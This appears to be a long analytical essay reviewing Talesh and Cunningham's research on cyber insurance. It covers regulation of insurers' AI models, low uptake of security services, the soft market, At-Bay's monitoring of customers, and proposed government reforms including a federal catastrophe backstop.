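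Talesh and Cunningham didn't test any cyber insurance model for proxy discrimination. The unequal treatment they documented was between large and small firms. Most research on proxy discrimination concerns insurance for individuals, but it could also affect small businesses. Guo and colleagues used data that included location and customer reviews, both of which might reflect the ethnicity of a shop's owner or its neighbourhood.

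Regulators have mostly responded by holding insurers responsible for the models they buy. In 2019 New York's insurance regulator told life insurers that they could not rely on a vendor's assurance that its product didn't discriminate, or use a vendor's trade secrets as an excuse for not checking. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, took a similar position for insurers generally in December 2023. In a model bulletin, it said that existing laws against unfair discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, and that it expects insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems and to examine the data and models they get from third parties. About half the states had adopted the bulletin by 2025.

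The bulletin is guidance on existing law, and it leaves most of the checking to insurers. A cyber insurer that follows it would have to find out how a vendor's AI model works and whether it is accurate enough for the job, but would not have to show that the model makes any customer more secure.

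## Why insurers changed security so little, and the reforms proposed

Scanning a customer's systems can help an insurer set a price, but it doesn't make those systems more secure. For that, the insurer has to get the customer to act, either by offering help or by requiring better security as a condition of cover. Talesh and Cunningham found that customers mostly ignored the help and that insurers rarely imposed such conditions.

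### Help before and after a breach

A company that bought cyber insurance usually got access to an online portal of pre-breach services. Talesh lists staff training, virus scans, password managers, templates for incident response plans, about five hours of a risk engineer's advice and a rehearsal of a cyberattack. Customers did not have to use any of these services.

More than one risk manager interviewed by Talesh and Cunningham estimated that under 10% of customers used the security services insurers offered. Many other interviewees also complained of low use.

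Cost was one reason insurers changed security so little. A security expert pointed out that an insurer can't provide $120,000 of protection for a $20,000 premium, so insurers offered cheap, generic services. Some customers feared that the insurer would use what it learned to dispute a later claim. Large companies often had their own security tools, and brokers often knew too little to explain the insurer's tools. One underwriter guessed that customers saw the services as a bonus because they already had the insurance as a safety net, which would be an example of moral hazard.

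Insurers kept adding services anyway because the services helped sell policies. A former broker counted more than eight new ones at AIG and about six at Beazley, and called the expansion a "land rush". This is some of Talesh's best evidence for calling the industry's efforts symbolic, since insurers benefited from offering the services whether or not anyone used them.

Customers did use the services offered after a breach. They could call a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who brought in investigators, public relations advisers and firms that monitor victims' credit records. A company under attack needs help at once, and the policy pays for it. Insurers also steered the choice of lawyer, sometimes by refusing to pay for firms they had not approved. Talesh and Cunningham conclude that insurers can change behaviour when the incentives are right. That seems fair, and it suggests that pre-breach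 services failed partly because insurers gave customers no incentive to use them.

Talesh and Cunningham give post-breach services little credit for security because they arrive too late to stop the attack. A good investigation could still prevent the next one, but Talesh gives some reason to doubt that this happens often. A lawyer told him that the approved firms discount their fees to win a large volume of cases, hand them to junior staff and give standard advice. (The lawyer's own firm seems to lose work to them.)

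### The soft-market explanation

Insurers told Talesh and Cunningham that they did not demand better security because buyers would go to a less strict rival. A wholesale broker said that whenever another company entered the market, "you scratch off another question" on the application form. This account fits the experience of the security officer whose premium fell after he corrected his form to show weaker security. But his story doesn't show whether the insurer saw the new answers and ignored them or never compared the two forms.

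Woods and Wolff give a similar account, based on public sources, in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (2024). Around 2000, insurers had few cyber customers and often audited them closely. AIG gave a 25% discount to companies with certified security, and one insurer estimated that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses. More insurers then entered the market, and buyers chose those with the shortest questionnaires and fewest requirements.

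But Woods and Wolff's history also suggests two reasons for inaction that would apply even if insurers had no fear of losing customers to rivals. First, cyber insurance was very profitable. In 2018 the median US cyber policy had a loss ratio of 35%, against 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. Second, lawsuits after data breaches were the main source of claims, and some insurers found that involving a lawyer early was the best way to limit the cost. An insurer in that position had little reason to spend money on its customers' security.

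### What happened when prices rose

Ransomware made cyber insurance much less profitable. Among the largest US cyber insurers, the median loss ratio rose from about a quarter in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2021, according to Woods and Wolff's figures. AIG's reached 131%, so its claims exceeded its premiums. Insurers raised prices sharply, and some reportedly refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack.

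This supports Talesh and Cunningham's explanation, because insurers became more demanding once buyers had fewer alternatives. However, insurers' losses rose at the same time as their bargaining power, so it is hard to tell which made them more demanding. The new demands weren't always based on good evidence. One insurer said it had overhauled its approach to ransomware using "my understanding and not … real data".

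It is also unclear how much safer the demands made customers. The median loss ratio in Woods and Wolff's table fell to about half in 2022. They say better security might explain the improvement, but so might outside events, such as the war in Ukraine disrupting ransomware gangs. Higher prices alone could also have lowered the ratio. If an insurer with a loss ratio of 75% raises prices by 50% and its claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 50%.

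Prices began to fall again in 2023, but the broad agreement on minimum controls that Trout and colleagues described in 2026 suggests that many of the new requirements survived. Competition alone therefore probably doesn't determine what insurers ask for. One possible reason is that when nearly every insurer asks for the same control, a buyer without it can't switch to a less demanding one. Agreement on a standard doesn't show how often insurers turn away customers who fall short of it, though. The soft market seems a good explanation for how little insurers demanded in 2019, but a weaker one for what they ask today.

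### Four reforms for insurers

Talesh and Cunningham want insurers to do four things:

- reassess each customer's risk throughout the policy, which they call continuous underwriting
- charge lower premiums for reliable evidence of good security
- require fixes before selling cover, where necessary
- help customers manage their risks until the policy ends.

Talesh and Cunningham say insurers will need to make such changes to have a chance of succeeding as regulators, but they don't predict that insurers will succeed. Their main example is At-Bay, one of the integrated insurers that build security scanning into their own business.

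At-Bay told Talesh and Cunningham that it repeated its underwriting scan of every customer about once a month. When the scan found a serious weakness, At-Bay's security team contacted the customer and offered to help fix it. In one case, almost two dozen customers were running Citrix software with a flaw that a ransomware campaign was exploiting.

The term "continuous underwriting" overstates what At-Bay did. At-Bay monitored customers continuously, but it said it would not cancel a policy because a weakness appeared partway through the term, and it told customers it was not seeking more money. A customer could therefore ignore the warning and keep its cover, at least until renewal, so At-Bay had most of its power when it sold the policy.

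It used that power to reward improvements. Applicants who added an email security gateway, for example, got much broader cover. Most made such changes between seeing a first quote and buying. But rewarding a particular product is risky if the insurer is wrong about how well it works, and Gallagher Re's puzzling result suggests that the insurer could be wrong about email gateways.

An insurer could reward results instead of judging products. Under a bonus-malus system, common in car insurance, premiums fall after years without a claim and rise after a claim. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021) simulated such a contract and found that it led the insured company to adopt a protective measure and raised the insurer's profit. The result held under different assumptions about the size of losses. Real customers may not respond as the simulation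 predicts, partly because claims are rare. Most careless companies would get the discount too, since a company with a 4% chance of a claim each year still has an 88% chance of three years without one, compared with 97% for a company with a 1% chance.

### Did At-Bay make its customers safer?

At-Bay's firmest rule was to refuse to insure any company with a remote-desktop port open to the internet. Such ports attract ransomware gangs, and At-Bay's interviewee said other insurers traced about 25% of their losses to them, while At-Bay had no such losses in 2018 and 2019. He also said At-Bay's customers made claims at less than half the industry's average rate.

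All these figures come from one interview with a company that was selling its model, and Talesh and Cunningham did not check them against claims records. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that At-Bay prevented attacks. An insurer that turns away risky companies will have fewer claims, but those companies may stay just as vulnerable and buy cover elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for insurance. One hundred have an open port and a 5% chance of an attack each year, and the other 900 have a 1% chance, so they can expect 14 attacks in total. If an insurer refuses the 100, it can expect only nine attacks among its customers, and its claim rate will fall from 1.4% to 1%, but the 1,000 companies can still expect 14. If 70 of the 100 close their ports to get cover, and their risk falls to 1%, the total drops to about 11. To know how much At-Bay's rule reduced attacks, a researcher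 would have to find out what happened to the companies it turned away.

The pandemic produced better evidence because it involved companies that were already customers. When their staff began working from home, some opened remote-desktop ports, and At-Bay warned them. Its interviewee estimated that about half fixed the problem within 24 hours and another 20% within two weeks. Most of the rest eventually followed, leaving "maybe three" still open, though Talesh and Cunningham write elsewhere that At-Bay had none. The interviewee did not say how many companies had opened ports, and some would have closed them without a warning. Still, a repair rate of about 70% is far above the response of less than 25% that Gallagher Re found even in the best warning programmes. Personal help with a single urgent flaw may work better than routine alerts.

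Later evidence on integrated insurers is encouraging, but it has similar problems and does not include an independent trial of the model. Woods and Wolff cite a report that one technology-based insurer's warnings led to a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from changes in ransomware gangs' activity.

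The model has still spread. Woods and Wolff describe established insurers buying or working with technology-based firms, and others forming partnerships with cloud companies. A cloud company can see whether a customer has turned on multi-factor authentication, which an external scan often can't detect. Google's partnership was at first open only to US customers with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion.

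Strict security conditions can also leave customers with less protection than they expect. Some security vendors offer warranties that pay if their product fails, and Woods and Wolff found that these warranties require far more of customers than cyber insurance does. The backup company Rubrik advertised a $5 million warranty, but customers had to complete health checks and follow its security advice, and those who stored 500 terabytes or less could get only $250,000. A salesperson at another vendor boasted that it had never paid out. Insurers that adopt Talesh and Cunningham's third reform would need to check that customers meet the security conditions before selling them a policy, or the conditions could become another reason to refuse a claim.

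### Four proposals for government

Talesh and Cunningham also proposed four measures for government. The first would require insurers to share anonymised data in a standard format. Talesh's book adds a proposal for a federal bureau to hold the data and publish statistics. One interviewee said a voluntary scheme would struggle because only insurers with little data to share would want to join.

A 2022 law moved the United States towards compulsory reporting of attacks to the government, though its details were still unsettled in early 2026. The law won't create the shared pool of insurers' claims that small insurers need to set prices.

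The second proposal is for partnerships between government, business and researchers to disrupt attacks. Such partnerships already exist in some form. In the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, a non-profit organisation, more than 150 participants, including companies and police forces, exchange information under a non-disclosure agreement. Talesh suggests adding a rapid alert system through which the government and insurers could warn customers of new threats. The partnership proposal is the easiest of the four to support but also the vaguest, since neither the article nor the book says how much more such partnerships should do.

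The third proposal is a federal privacy law. A company that suffers a breach may have to follow the notification rules of many states, and a federal law would replace them with one set. That would reduce legal costs, but it would improve security only if the law also set security standards, so Talesh wants it to include a minimum standard, perhaps adjusted for company size. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law when his book appeared in 2025.

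The book also proposes reforms beyond the original four. Talesh wants software makers to be liable for damage caused by known flaws they leave unpatched, and he argues that government should stop assuming without evidence that insurers improve security. The liability proposal addresses a problem that insurers can do little about, because their customers can't fix a supplier's faulty code.

### The federal backstop

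The fourth and most ambitious proposal is a financial backstop, under which the government would help pay insured losses after a catastrophic cyberattack. *Uncle Sam Re*, a companion article by Cunningham and Talesh based on the same 60 interviews, sets it out as a draft law. The Treasury secretary could certify an attack as catastrophic if insured cyber losses passed $10 billion or seemed likely to. This threshold is higher than a year's premiums for the whole US cyber insurance market, which Talesh puts at $6.5 billion in his book. An initial $50 billion would then be available to insurers. Cunningham and Talesh admit that the $10 billion threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the $50 billion is a wild guess.

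Insurers that chose to join would have to require every cyber customer to meet a basic level of security set by federal officials and to report incidents promptly. They would also have to accept the government's finding on who carried out an attack and stop using war exclusions to deny cyber claims.

The last two conditions respond to the NotPetya attack of 2017. Merck, a drug company, suffered about $900 million in damage, and many of its property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. To win such a case, an insurer has to show that a government was behind the attack, often without access to the secret intelligence that could prove it. Cunningham and Talesh thought the insurers would probably lose, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023.

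They modelled the draft on the federal terrorism insurance programme created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but changed it considerably.

| | Terrorism programme | Proposed cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses needed for federal help | $200 million (2020) | $10 billion |
| Insurer pays a deductible | Yes | No |
| Government recovers its money | Yes, 140% of its spending through later surcharges | Not required, though Congress could decide to after an attack |
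| Attacks by foreign governments | Not covered | Covered |
| Main duty of insurers | Offer terrorism cover and disclose its price | Require basic security and incident reports from customers |

The security conditions are the cleverest part of the plan because they address the soft-market problem directly. A single insurer that demands better security may lose customers to a rival, but if most insurers join the programme, those customers will face the same demands almost everywhere. However, a small company that can't meet the standard could find it hard to buy insurance at all.

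One objection is moral hazard. With no deductible and no certain repayment, an insurer would have less reason to limit how many of its customers rely on the same cloud provider, because taxpayers would bear much of the loss if that provider failed. The trigger is also abrupt. Insurers would get no help after a $9.9 billion attack, but after a $10.1 billion attack they could get help even with losses below the threshold.

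The draft tries to prevent carelessness through the security standard, and insurers would still pay for every attack below $10 billion. Both give insurers reasons to prevent ordinary losses, but neither stops an insurer from covering too many customers that depend on one provider. Those customers could all meet the standard and still go offline when the provider fails. Cunningham and Talesh defend the lack of a deductible by arguing that few insurers could afford a large one after such a disaster, and they think Congress could better decide on repayment at the time. That is a good argument against a very large deductible, but a smaller one, set in advance according to what each insurer could afford, would leave insurers with some of the risk they create. Cunningham and Talesh do accept that surcharges on cyber policies could help pay for the programme.

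Giving up war exclusions could also leave insurers worse off in some cases. If a foreign government caused $5 billion of insured losses, participating insurers would have to pay the claims without any federal money.

Talesh repeated the proposal in his 2025 book, where he wrote that cyber insurance still had no federal backstop. By then, the Treasury had reached only a "tentative conclusion" that the government should explore one.
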